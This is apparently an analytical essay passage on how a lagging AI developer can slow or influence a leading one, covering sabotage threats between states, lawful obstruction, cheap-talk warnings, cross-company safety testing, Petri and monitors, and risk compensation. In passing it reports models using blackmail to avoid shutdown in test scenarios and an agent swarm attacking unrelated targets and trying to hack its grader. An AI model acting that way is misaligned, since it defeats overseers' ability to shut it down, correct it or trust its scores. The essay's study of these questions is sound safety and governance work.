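*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a MIRI research agenda, considers a world in which threats of sabotage keep AI development slow. It rates the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. For the arrangement to last, projects would need enough security to stop terrorists from stealing a model, but not enough to keep out a rival government. Any large improvement in security could upset that balance.

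Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their own projects and infrastructure harder to disable. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one state total dominance. He also reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe the competition as gradual. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, which for a lagging state would mean preparing to survive being second rather than attacking the leader.

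### Threatening to win and threatening to reach an agreement

B could use a threat to hold A back until B had overtaken it. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article presenting MAIM to the public, describes a similar use by the leader, in which the United States threatens rival projects partly to keep its advantage. Such a threat gives the other side no good reason to comply. B would win if A stopped and attack if A continued, so A would do better to protect its project and prepare to hit back.

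B could instead promise to leave A's project alone if A accepted limits that would also bind B. Both might open their largest data centres to inspectors and agree not to automate AI research fully until they had better evidence that they could control the result. A would lose its chance to dominate B, but it would keep its AI industry and no longer have to fear that B would dominate it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary states would not accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop cheating, and that the threat of sabotage would help enforce the halt.

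Such a threat works partly through persuasion. B can lower A's chance of winning by threatening its project, and can make winning less attractive by giving A evidence that it might lose control of a superintelligence. If the evidence convinces A, a smaller threat is enough. B also has to convince A that the attacks will stop once A complies, because otherwise A gains nothing by complying.

A could improve the bargain by offering B a share in the benefits. B would then have less to fear from A's victory and less reason to attack. Mueller's paper for Kreps and colleagues sets out three ways for a state to avert attacks on its AI projects: it can protect them, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive through openness or shared technology. The first two would not reduce B's fear of A's victory.

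Coercion can also undermine persuasion. A state under threat has good reason to suspect that its rival is exaggerating the danger to slow it down. B could ease that suspicion by opening its data centres to inspection first, or by sharing safety tests that A can repeat on its own systems.

MIRI also calls getting inspections through threats circular. B would get inspections by threatening to attack if A crosses the line, but B needs inspections to know when A has crossed it. One solution is to draw the line at something B can already see. MIRI suggests restricting the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. This would give both states more warning but also limit civilian AI, so A would have to give up much more. Barnett and Scher leave open how states could move from mutual threats to a verified agreement, and suggest studying credible promises of non-aggression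 and ways to share the benefits.

### What a company can do within the law

Only a state could realistically follow this strategy. A company's staff could go to prison for attacking a rival's data centre, and the company would have no forces of its own to deter retaliation. A's government might treat the attack as a threat to national security. The company would also lose its standing to argue for safety, since regulators would have little reason to believe its warnings about A's system, and A would be unlikely to give the company's researchers access to it.

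A lagging company can still slow its rival lawfully. It can sue, complain to competition authorities, hire the rival's researchers or lobby for rules that would affect the rival most.

Elon Musk's dispute with OpenAI is a well-documented example. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and started a competing company, xAI, in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, claiming it had abandoned its founding promise to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. He later asked a federal court to block its conversion into a for-profit company while the case continued. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused, but offered an early trial on part of the case. OpenAI countersued in April, accusing Musk of using bad-faith tactics to slow it down for his own benefit. That October, OpenAI completed a revised restructuring that left its non-profit parent in control.

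Musk's earlier support for a pause raised the same question about his motives. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. He had registered xAI as a company that same month. He had warned about the dangers of AI for years and may have been sincere, but a pause would also have given his new company time to catch up.

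Lawful obstruction can have the same drawback as sabotage. A lawsuit that delays A by two months reduces the lead that A could have used for safety work. A law requiring six weeks of testing before release would slow A too, but if it also applied to B, A would keep its lead and both companies would have to do the testing. B's support for such a law would also be easier to believe, because the law would burden B as well.

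## Persuading the leader with arguments and evidence

B can also leave the decision to A and try to change A's mind. For this to work, A must be unaware of the danger or underestimate it, and it must believe B. A must also care enough to act once it understands the danger, and be able to accept the delay.

The payoffs from the earlier examples show how these conditions fit together. Suppose B suspects that A's next system has a flaw that will cause a disaster unless A spends six weeks finding and fixing it. A thinks the flaw exists with probability *p*, so going ahead is worth 1 − *p* to A. If A stops to look, there is some chance, *k*, that a rival overtakes it in the meantime. Stopping is then worth 1 − *k* × *e*, where *e* is A's enmity toward that rival. (This assumes that the repair works and that the rival's system is safe.) A stops if

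*p* > *k* × *e*.

If *k* is 20 percent and A's enmity is 0.5, A stops when it puts the chance of a flaw above 10 percent.

Evidence from B can change A's decision only by raising *p*. If A already puts *p* at 30 percent and goes ahead because it cares more about winning, B has nothing useful to tell it. Many people at the leading companies seem to be in roughly this position. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from AI company employees, includes a comment by Leo Gao of OpenAI, who thinks that the race is deadly but that nobody is willing to stop alone.

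High enmity makes A slower to act, and so does the desire for profit, which the formula leaves out. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a slowdown.

A's lead may also be too short for the repair. If its lead were one month instead of three, A would be behind before it finished a six-week repair. If *k* rises to 60 percent, A stops only when *p* is above 30 percent. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A delay short enough to keep A ahead of a Chinese rival may still let an American one overtake it.

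### Why a rival's warning counts for less

B gains if A slows down, whether or not the flaw exists, so A has to consider how often B would raise a false alarm. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it, and the receiver can't check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry information when the two sides want partly the same thing, but that it carries less the more their interests differ. A and B both want to avoid a disaster, so A can learn something from B's warning.

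Say A starts by putting the chance of a flaw at 5 percent. B always warns A if the flaw exists, and warns with probability *q* if it does not. After a warning, A's estimate should be

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × *q*).

If B would give the warning in any case, *q* is 1 and A's estimate stays at 5 percent. If *q* is 0.5, the estimate rises to about 9.5 percent, just short of the 10 percent at which A would stop. If *q* is 0.1, it rises to 34 percent. If A's lead is shorter and A would stop only above 30 percent, *q* must be below about 0.12. B therefore needs a better reputation for honesty when the race is close.

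A costly signal is one that only a sincere sender would find worth sending. Suppose B's enmity toward A is also 0.5, and A will heed the warning if B sends the signal. If there is no flaw, A's delay raises B's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to B. If there is a flaw, B gets 0 if A goes ahead and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 if A stops to repair it. A signal that reduces B's payoff by more than 0.1 but less than 0.6 is therefore worth sending only if B believes the flaw is real.

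B's warning is more credible if B accepts the same restraint it asks of A. If B also stops for six weeks, it gains no ground on A, so it can no longer gain the 0.1 from a false alarm. Even a modest downside to lying would then leave B worse off for doing it. However, a third developer could still use the six weeks to overtake them both.

But a costly signal shows only that B believes its own warning. B could be sincere and wrong.

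### Evidence that A can check

B can best address this distrust by giving A a test it can repeat. If B finds that a model deceives its users, it can send A the prompts, settings and scoring rules it used, so that A can run the test itself and ignore B's motives. A might still suspect B of running a hundred tests and sending only the worst result. B can respond by sending all the results or by telling A beforehand what it plans to measure.

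Evidence about the lagging developer's model may not apply to the leader's, so a test on the leader's own system is more persuasive. The lagging developer can buy access to the models the leader sells, but not to the leader's internal models, which are likely to be the most dangerous.

A neutral evaluator could examine those and report to both sides. It would need to be independent of both A and B, which is difficult when A grants its access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, based on Reuters reporting, notes experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

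### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried something close to this. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their results that August. Each company relaxed some of the usual external safeguards on its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, kept to their safeguards when users tried to talk them out of it, made up facts, or schemed. The Claude models were good at putting the developer's instructions first, but it was easier to persuade them to drop their safeguards than it was with OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of one set of factual questions, which kept their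 errors low. The OpenAI models answered more of the questions and got more of them wrong.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, self-preservation and sabotage. It found o3 at least as well behaved as its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, such as planning an attack. In artificial scenarios, models from both companies sometimes used blackmail to avoid being shut down.

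Both companies published results that favoured their rival, which makes the findings more believable than a list of the rival's faults would have been.

There is no clear evidence that either company changed a model because of the exercise. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-5, released in August, did better on flattery, made-up answers and misuse. But GPT-5 was in development well before the tests, and OpenAI had already withdrawn a GPT-4o update in April because the update flattered users too much.

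The exercise also did not end the companies' mutual suspicion. Shortly before they published their findings, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of use. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing.

The tests show that close competitors can exchange evidence and accept some embarrassment. But neither company asked the other to delay anything, so the tests don't show that B could persuade A to give up six weeks.

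### Five conditions for cooperation

A 2019 paper by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, summarised in OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), sets out when competing companies would cooperate, meaning that they take proper precautions while continuing to compete. They think cooperation is more likely when trust is high, both sides gain from safety, a company loses little by being careful when its rival is not, carelessness brings little advantage, and a failure would hurt everyone.

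B starts at a disadvantage on trust, for the reasons above. The paper suggests that companies build trust by disclosing what they spend on safety, committing publicly to a high standard and working together on benchmarks.

The third condition is low exposure. A's exposure is what it expects to lose if it is careful and B is not (*k* × *e* in the earlier formula). Law can reduce this exposure. When the European Union required lead-free solder in electronics, manufacturers that complied had little to fear from those that did not, because noncompliant manufacturers could not sell their products there. A law requiring safety tests before release would similarly protect A in the market, but B could still use an untested system internally to speed up its research.

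In AI, it is harder to keep the advantage of ignoring a standard low. A company has no reason to ignore the standard for USB connectors, because its products would not fit anyone's computer. But an unsafe AI model may work well for customers until it fails. B can make carelessness less tempting by making precautions easier to adopt, for instance by sharing its safety methods.

Safety can also benefit competitors jointly. All airlines gain from strict safety regulation because it makes passengers trust flying in general. A and B could hope to gain similar trust from customers who are nervous about AI.

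Harm is also often shared. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up and paid for its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because an accident at one plant damaged the whole industry. B's evidence can do most on this condition, by showing A that the danger is real and would affect A too. B can also earn some trust by behaving well. Arguments alone do little to change exposure and advantage, which depend mainly on the law and on what B does.

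### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research, and warned that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. By July 2026, 1,171 employees had signed it, and Fudenberg and Koh put the number at more than 1,300 in September. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

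Signing the letter committed no company to anything, but John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said one reason to sign was that the letter helped create common knowledge. Each signatory might already have been worried in private, but now they all knew that the others were worried, and knew that the others knew it. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

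Amodei followed with his own call for slower development on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

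Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He said that events had changed his mind, including an accident at a rival company. His example is more encouraging for a B with strong evidence than for one with only arguments.

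He proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said Amodei's essay pointed towards the right path, though the details still needed work. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

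Musk then qualified his support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to address Amodei's first worry, because an unreleased model can still help build the next one.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. According to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat, he implied a few days later that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and cited Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the staff letter, which shows that an employee's signature does little to commit the company.

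Amodei made his appeal when Anthropic was leading the race or close to it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as currently winning, citing two profitable quarters and its success against OpenAI. In capability, no company was clearly ahead of all the others. So a leader, or joint leader, was asking its rivals to slow down along with it, rather than B persuading A, and the rivals had less to lose by agreeing. A follower benefits when the leader slows, so Musk had reason to say his three words whether or not he meant them. Altman's promise was more credible because outsiders could see whether he kept it.

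### What the companies did next

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to carry out its own promise by giving access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings but could insist on narrow redactions, which METR could criticise publicly.

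Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible, but it gives some other evaluators less freedom. The biosecurity group SecureBio, for example, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish.

The first results of METR's access to Anthropic show why rivals find it hard to persuade each other. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers go faster. A rival therefore had to take METR's word for much of the case,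 even though METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises both companies for making the commitment but concludes that it has not fully held up in practice. He thinks well-meaning companies still have intellectual property to hide.

Anthropic made a larger sacrifice in the autumn, which Amodei disclosed on 30 November. It delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said it would use the time to improve the model's security and alignment, and would wait longer if progress was too slow. Anthropic also waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on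 superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following.

This is a costly signal by the test set out earlier, because six weeks is a large part of a lead that may be only a few months. The sacrifice is somewhat smaller than it looks, though, because Anthropic continued with smaller experiments during the delay. Some of the work also has commercial value. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Better security protects its trade secrets as well as the public.

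Other leading companies again voiced support. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Hassabis backed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. But Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. These releases don't show that Google was holding back, though releases are an imperfect measure of the pace of research.

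In late September the leading companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws or real enforcement. The companies had quickly matched each other's promises to admit inspectors, which meant giving up some secrecy. But they had no common limit on speed, and such a limit could make any of them lose the race.

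### Does slowing down protect the companies in front?

Amodei's critics say he is asking for rules that would suit Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argues that fixed costs take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. For example, a $20 million audit would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion, but half at a start-up with $40 million.

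Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei wrote pages about making AI trustworthy without addressing how to make regulators trustworthy. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

Amodei has conceded part of this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation on risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies, wider powers to control the pace of AI development, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. The essay's timing added to the suspicion, since it appeared eleven days after Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market flotation in history.

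A call for a slowdown would draw no less suspicion from B than from a leader. Critics suspect a leader of trying to preserve its lead, and A would suspect B of trying to catch up. Since either can have a selfish motive, it is more useful to look at whom the proposal would burden most. Requiring an expensive audit of every developer would burden small companies most, whereas a compulsory wait before new models do research would most burden whichever company relies most on AI to build AI, probably one at the front.

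### Private advice, public appeals and outside pressure

B could take its evidence to A privately. It could then include details that would be dangerous or embarrassing to publish, and A could change course without admitting a mistake. But if A ignored the warning, nobody else would know. Because competition law limits talks between rivals, Amodei wants governments to facilitate them and grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

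A public appeal puts more pressure on A, because customers, journalists and A's own staff can ask what it has done in response. Altman's promise on evaluators came within hours of a public essay, and it's hard to imagine a private letter having the same effect. But A can satisfy the public with a general endorsement, so B would do better to ask for something specific that outsiders can check, as Amodei did with the evaluators.

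A's own employees may be more persuasive than B. They know A's systems, and many of them own shares in A, so they stand to lose money if their warnings slow it down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were putting competition ahead of safety. Amodei's September essay came a few days later, though the timing doesn't prove that Coxon influenced it. Ya Libnan reported that by late November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

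B can also influence A through the people both want to hire. Amodei asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He claims that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this, and that the approach also works for a company in second place, though less powerfully. He has an obvious interest in believing this. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may name a safety practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other company about how much the practice matters to recruits.

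A law that made B slow down too would lower A's risk of being overtaken, so A could slow down even if it thought the danger was smaller. Events since September suggest that getting such a law is slow, even when the heads of the leading companies ask for it.

If B is a Chinese developer and A an American one, B has little hope of influencing Washington by lobbying. But the two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. B could use such a hotline to report a failure in its own systems, with enough detail for A to look for the same fault. Admitting a failure would lose B some prestige and reveal a weakness, so A would have more reason to believe the report than a warning from B about A's systems.

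## Giving the leader safety tools and research

If B cannot convince A that the danger justifies a delay, B can try to shorten the delay. In the earlier example, a six-week repair gave a rival a 20 percent chance of overtaking A, so A stopped only if it put the chance of a flaw above 10 percent. If B's tool cuts the repair to three weeks and the rival's chance to 5 percent, A needs to put the chance of a flaw only above 2.5 percent, so it could stop without raising its estimate of the danger.

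### What A can afford

Suppose A leads B by three months and has refused a safety measure that would take five months. If A adopted it while B kept going, A would end up two months behind B. B then develops a tool that does the same job in two months. A can use the tool and still be a month ahead, so it may now accept the measure it had refused.

The result depends on both the lead and the cost. The table shows where A stands after the safety work if B does not pause:

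| A's lead | Work takes 5 months | Work takes 4 months | Work takes 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month ahead | 2 months ahead | 4 months ahead |
| 3 months | 2 months behind | 1 month behind | 1 month ahead |
| 1 month | 4 months behind | 3 months behind | 1 month behind |

Cutting the work from five months to four might take B a lot of research, but it doesn't keep A ahead in any row where A would otherwise fall behind. Cutting it to two months does so only in the middle row. With a six-month lead, A would stay ahead even without a tool, but the two-month version saves it three months that it can spend on more safety work or on going faster. With a one-month lead, A falls behind even with the better tool.

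B's choices also affect A's lead. If B takes the same two months to make its own system safe, A keeps its three-month lead. If building the tool takes a month that B would have spent catching up, A's lead grows to four months.

Some safety measures cost money or reduce performance instead of taking time. For example, a developer that has a second model check every answer must pay to run both. A smaller checker that worked as well would cost less to run, and A might then use it on all its products.

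B's reason to help weakens as its enmity rises. Say A is certain to win, and B's tool raises A's chance of building a safe system from 80 to 90 percent. With an enmity of 0.5, A's safe victory is worth 0.5 to B, so the tool is worth 0.05. With an enmity of 1, the tool is worth nothing to B.

### What B can hand over

Tests for dangerous behaviour are the easiest to share, because most need only a model's answers. If B writes a test for lying or sabotage, A can run it on an internal model that B never sees. Monitoring methods are also fairly easy to share, because A can often add a monitor to an AI system without retraining it. The monitor watches the system at work and raises an alarm if, say, the system tries to copy itself or delete a log.

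Training methods are harder to transfer. A method that makes B's model more honest may fail on A's larger model or weaken its other abilities, so A would have to repeat B's experiments. Interpretability tools examine the calculations inside a model, so B would need access to those calculations to adapt a tool to A's model. A is unlikely to give B that access, so A's own staff would have to adapt the tool.

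B can also tell A what did not work. In 2023 Anthropic and an independent group reported promising results with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can sometimes recognise as concepts. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that these features were worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. A report like that can save another developer months of work while doing little to make its models more powerful.

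*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* lists other forms of help, including sharing reports of accidents and near misses, and sharing computing power for safety work. Sharing computing power would suit a B that is well funded but short of good ideas. It could also help a small developer that would otherwise skip tests it could not afford.

### Whether rivals adopt each other's tools

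Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, is a free tool that automates safety tests. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an assistant discovering fraud at the company where it works. One AI model, the auditor, then plays the user and simulates the situation over many exchanges with the model being tested. Another model, the judge, scores the conversation for deception, flattery and willingness to help with harmful requests. The first tests covered 14 leading models, according to The Decoder. Anthropic says researchers can test an idea in minutes, which could lower A's safety tax.

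Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios to the testing tool and made it harder for models to recognise a test. Mitchell's *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026) reported in May that the company had transferred Petri's development to an independent non-profit. Petri's third version, released at the same time, has an add-on that runs tests with the instructions and software that surround a model in real use.

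Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute tried an early version on that model and later made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. When Anthropic announced the transfer, it named the institute as an outside user but did not name any rival developer. Anthropic also used earlier versions of its auditing tools on OpenAI's models when the two companies tested each other's systems, but this doesn't show that OpenAI adopted the tools. A competitor could run the free code without telling anyone, so the lack of a named rival doesn't prove that none has used it. Still, B would want better evidence than this before counting on A to adopt its tools.

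The UK institute's own testing software, Inspect, offers somewhat better evidence. The institute released it free in 2024, and Anthropic built Petri on it. A leading developer therefore adopted an outsider's tool and gave others something more useful in return. But the institute doesn't compete with Anthropic, so Anthropic had little reason to suspect its motives. Anthropic said that transferring Petri to Meridian Labs would help people across the industry see its results as neutral. B could also hand its own tools to an outside organization.

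Sparse autoencoders are a clearer example of rivals using each other's safety research. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4 in June 2024, and Google DeepMind released a set of autoencoders for its Gemma models the next month. This shows that research spreads quickly, but not that any company delayed or changed a product because of it.

Commercial tools can spread at least as fast. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to other software, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google both announced support for it within five months. Customers wanted different companies' models to work with the same software, which gave OpenAI and Google a reason to adopt a rival's standard. A is more likely to adopt a safety tool from B if the tool also makes A's product more reliable or cheaper to run.

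### Research that also makes AI more capable

The safety research that rivals most want may also speed up the race. In 2022 the American company Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, a safety method that trains models to criticise and improve their own answers according to written principles. Two years later a Chinese competitor, DeepSeek, reported that using the method to train its V3 model had significantly improved performance on questions with no single right answer.

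The best-known dispute over such research concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer. Developers then train the first model to earn high scores from the second. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind together published an influential version in 2017 to teach AI goals that are hard to write down precisely. They used about 900 human comparisons to train a simulated figure to do a backflip.

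The method was also good for business. In January 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, whose release that November set off a rush of investment in competing products.

Some safety researchers think the work on RLHF did more harm than good, because it made language models pleasant enough to sell and the money that followed left less time to solve harder safety problems. The method also rewards a model for pleasing people, which can hide its faults without removing them. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because the model flattered users, and said extra training on users' ratings was partly to blame.

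Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 research, defended it in 2023. He thought it had little effect on the speed of AI progress, because models that only imitate good answers do nearly as well, and companies would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He argued that without RLHF, people might have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more sudden jump in its abilities. He also thought researchers had to get the basic method working before they could tackle tasks where people can't reliably judge the answers.

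The dispute depends largely on how soon someone else would have developed RLHF, which nobody can observe. If companies would have developed it soon anyway, the early research did little to speed up the race, but also little to make their models safer earlier. B faces the same problem, because the methods that are safest to give away are those A would soon discover without help, and these save A the least time.

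### Choosing who gets the information

One response is selective sharing, in which a developer gives safety information to some developers and withholds it from others. Karnofsky describes how this might work for a leading company that expects to build transformative AI within a year, with at least six months before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. Great harm could result if a careless developer got the company's most powerful model before anyone had made it safe. But the company could reduce the danger by explaining where security holes and unintended goals tend to come from, because even a careless developer might use this information to fix its own system.

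Much of the information falls between those cases. Advice on avoiding a dangerous AI often overlaps with advice on building a powerful one. Evidence of the scale of the danger can also reveal how capable the best systems have become, which might encourage others to race. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting evidence from METR's assessment.

Karnofsky suggests deciding case by case and sharing some of this information only with developers that are likely to make a serious effort on safety. He also imagines a neutral international agency that would encourage good sharing practices and distribute safety research. He leaves open how to decide which developers are careful enough. A lagging company deciding this itself would have a reason to judge its closest rivals careless.

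B is in a different position from Karnofsky's leading company, because A already knows much of what B has learned about building powerful AI. The greater danger may be that B helps developers further back. Suppose a third developer, C, is four months behind A. B has a training method that lets A finish its safety work in two months, but the method also contains a shortcut that A already knows and C does not. If B gives the method only to A, C is still two months behind when A finishes the work. If B publishes the method and the shortcut saves C two months, C has caught up by the time A finishes.

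If B shares a safety method only with A, outsiders can't check or improve it, and other developers whose systems are dangerous don't benefit. B could publish a test for a problem but give only A the training method that fixes it. But even a test can help people build more capable AI. For example, a developer can also use a test for dangerous hacking skills to find out which of its models is best at hacking.

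### When a safety improvement raises the risk

B's help could also backfire by making A willing to use a system it would otherwise have kept switched off. This would be risk compensation, in which someone takes more risk because each risky step has become less dangerous. Stafford and colleagues distinguish it from moral hazard, in which someone takes more risk because another party will bear the harm.

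In their model, if researchers make a state's most powerful version of a technology safer, each use is less likely to cause a disaster, but the state may then choose it over the weaker version that it understands better. Solving the model with the settings in the paper's two charts, where each use of the better-understood version has a 5 percent risk of disaster, gives these results for a race with one state ahead:

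| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | Risk that the race ends in disaster, enmity 0.3 | Risk that the race ends in disaster, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 4% | 24% |
| 19% | 10% | 20% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

At an enmity of 0.3 and a risk of 22 percent, both states wait while one is ahead. If they draw level, they use the weaker, safer version. When the risk falls to 19 percent, the leader starts using the safer version at once, and both use the powerful one if they draw level. At 16 percent, both use the most powerful version they have from the start. Although the technology is safer than it was at 22 percent, the race is now more than four times as likely to end in disaster. Even at 6 percent, the race is slightly more dangerous than it was at 22 percent.

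At an enmity of 0.6, the states are so keen to win that they use their most powerful versions at every level of risk in the table. Safety research can't lead them to use more powerful ones, so each improvement makes the race safer. Help from B is therefore least likely to backfire when the race is already reckless. If rivals are still holding back, a small improvement can make the race more dangerous by encouraging them to use more powerful versions.

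The formal proof covers two evenly matched states, and holds only if the safer version has a low enough risk and a moderate chance of success. Stafford and colleagues' calculations suggest that the pattern also holds when one state is ahead. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have held back from using for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. After a partial improvement in safety, governments might decide that the weapons were safe enough to use, even if they were still very dangerous.

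Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it can reduce the danger substantially, but they don't conclude that researchers should stop sharing it. Researchers could also improve a less powerful version of the technology, so that states have a good alternative to the most dangerous one.

AI companies seem to fall between the two columns. They compete hard to release their best models, but Meta has delayed a model over safety concerns, and Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. A modest fix might be enough for a company to release a model it had held back. This danger is smaller if B gives A a test instead of a fix, because a test that finds a new fault makes A's system look less safe. The theoretical model leaves out this benefit because it assumes that states already know the risks. But a test that misses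 a fault could give A false confidence.

### If only careful developers use the tools

Another objection is that careful developers will adopt voluntary safety measures and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them and take the lead. More capable AI then helps the reckless developers attract investment and speed up their research, which widens the gap. On this view, safety research could leave less careful developers in the lead unless laws require everyone to apply it.

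The argument holds for research that adds to a careful developer's workload. Suppose A is careful and leads C, a reckless developer, by one month. If researchers show that A's system needs another two-month check, A will do the check and C will overtake it. A tool that makes existing safety work faster has the opposite effect. If A already spends five months on a safety measure and B's tool cuts that to two, A gains three months on C. B can therefore help a careful leader most by starting with the safety work that takes the leader longest.

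Reckless developers may also use a safety tool if it takes almost no money or effort or makes their products better, as DeepSeek did with constitutional AI. Caution does not always put a company behind. Anthropic does more safety testing than many of its competitors, yet in 2026 it was at or near the front. That may change if safety work becomes more expensive or if AI does more of the research, since a short delay would then mean losing more progress.

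A good tool can also make a law easier to pass. Legislators can more reasonably require a test once a company has shown that it works and takes two weeks. The law would cover C too. But a tool does not create the political support that such a law needs.

### What competition law allows

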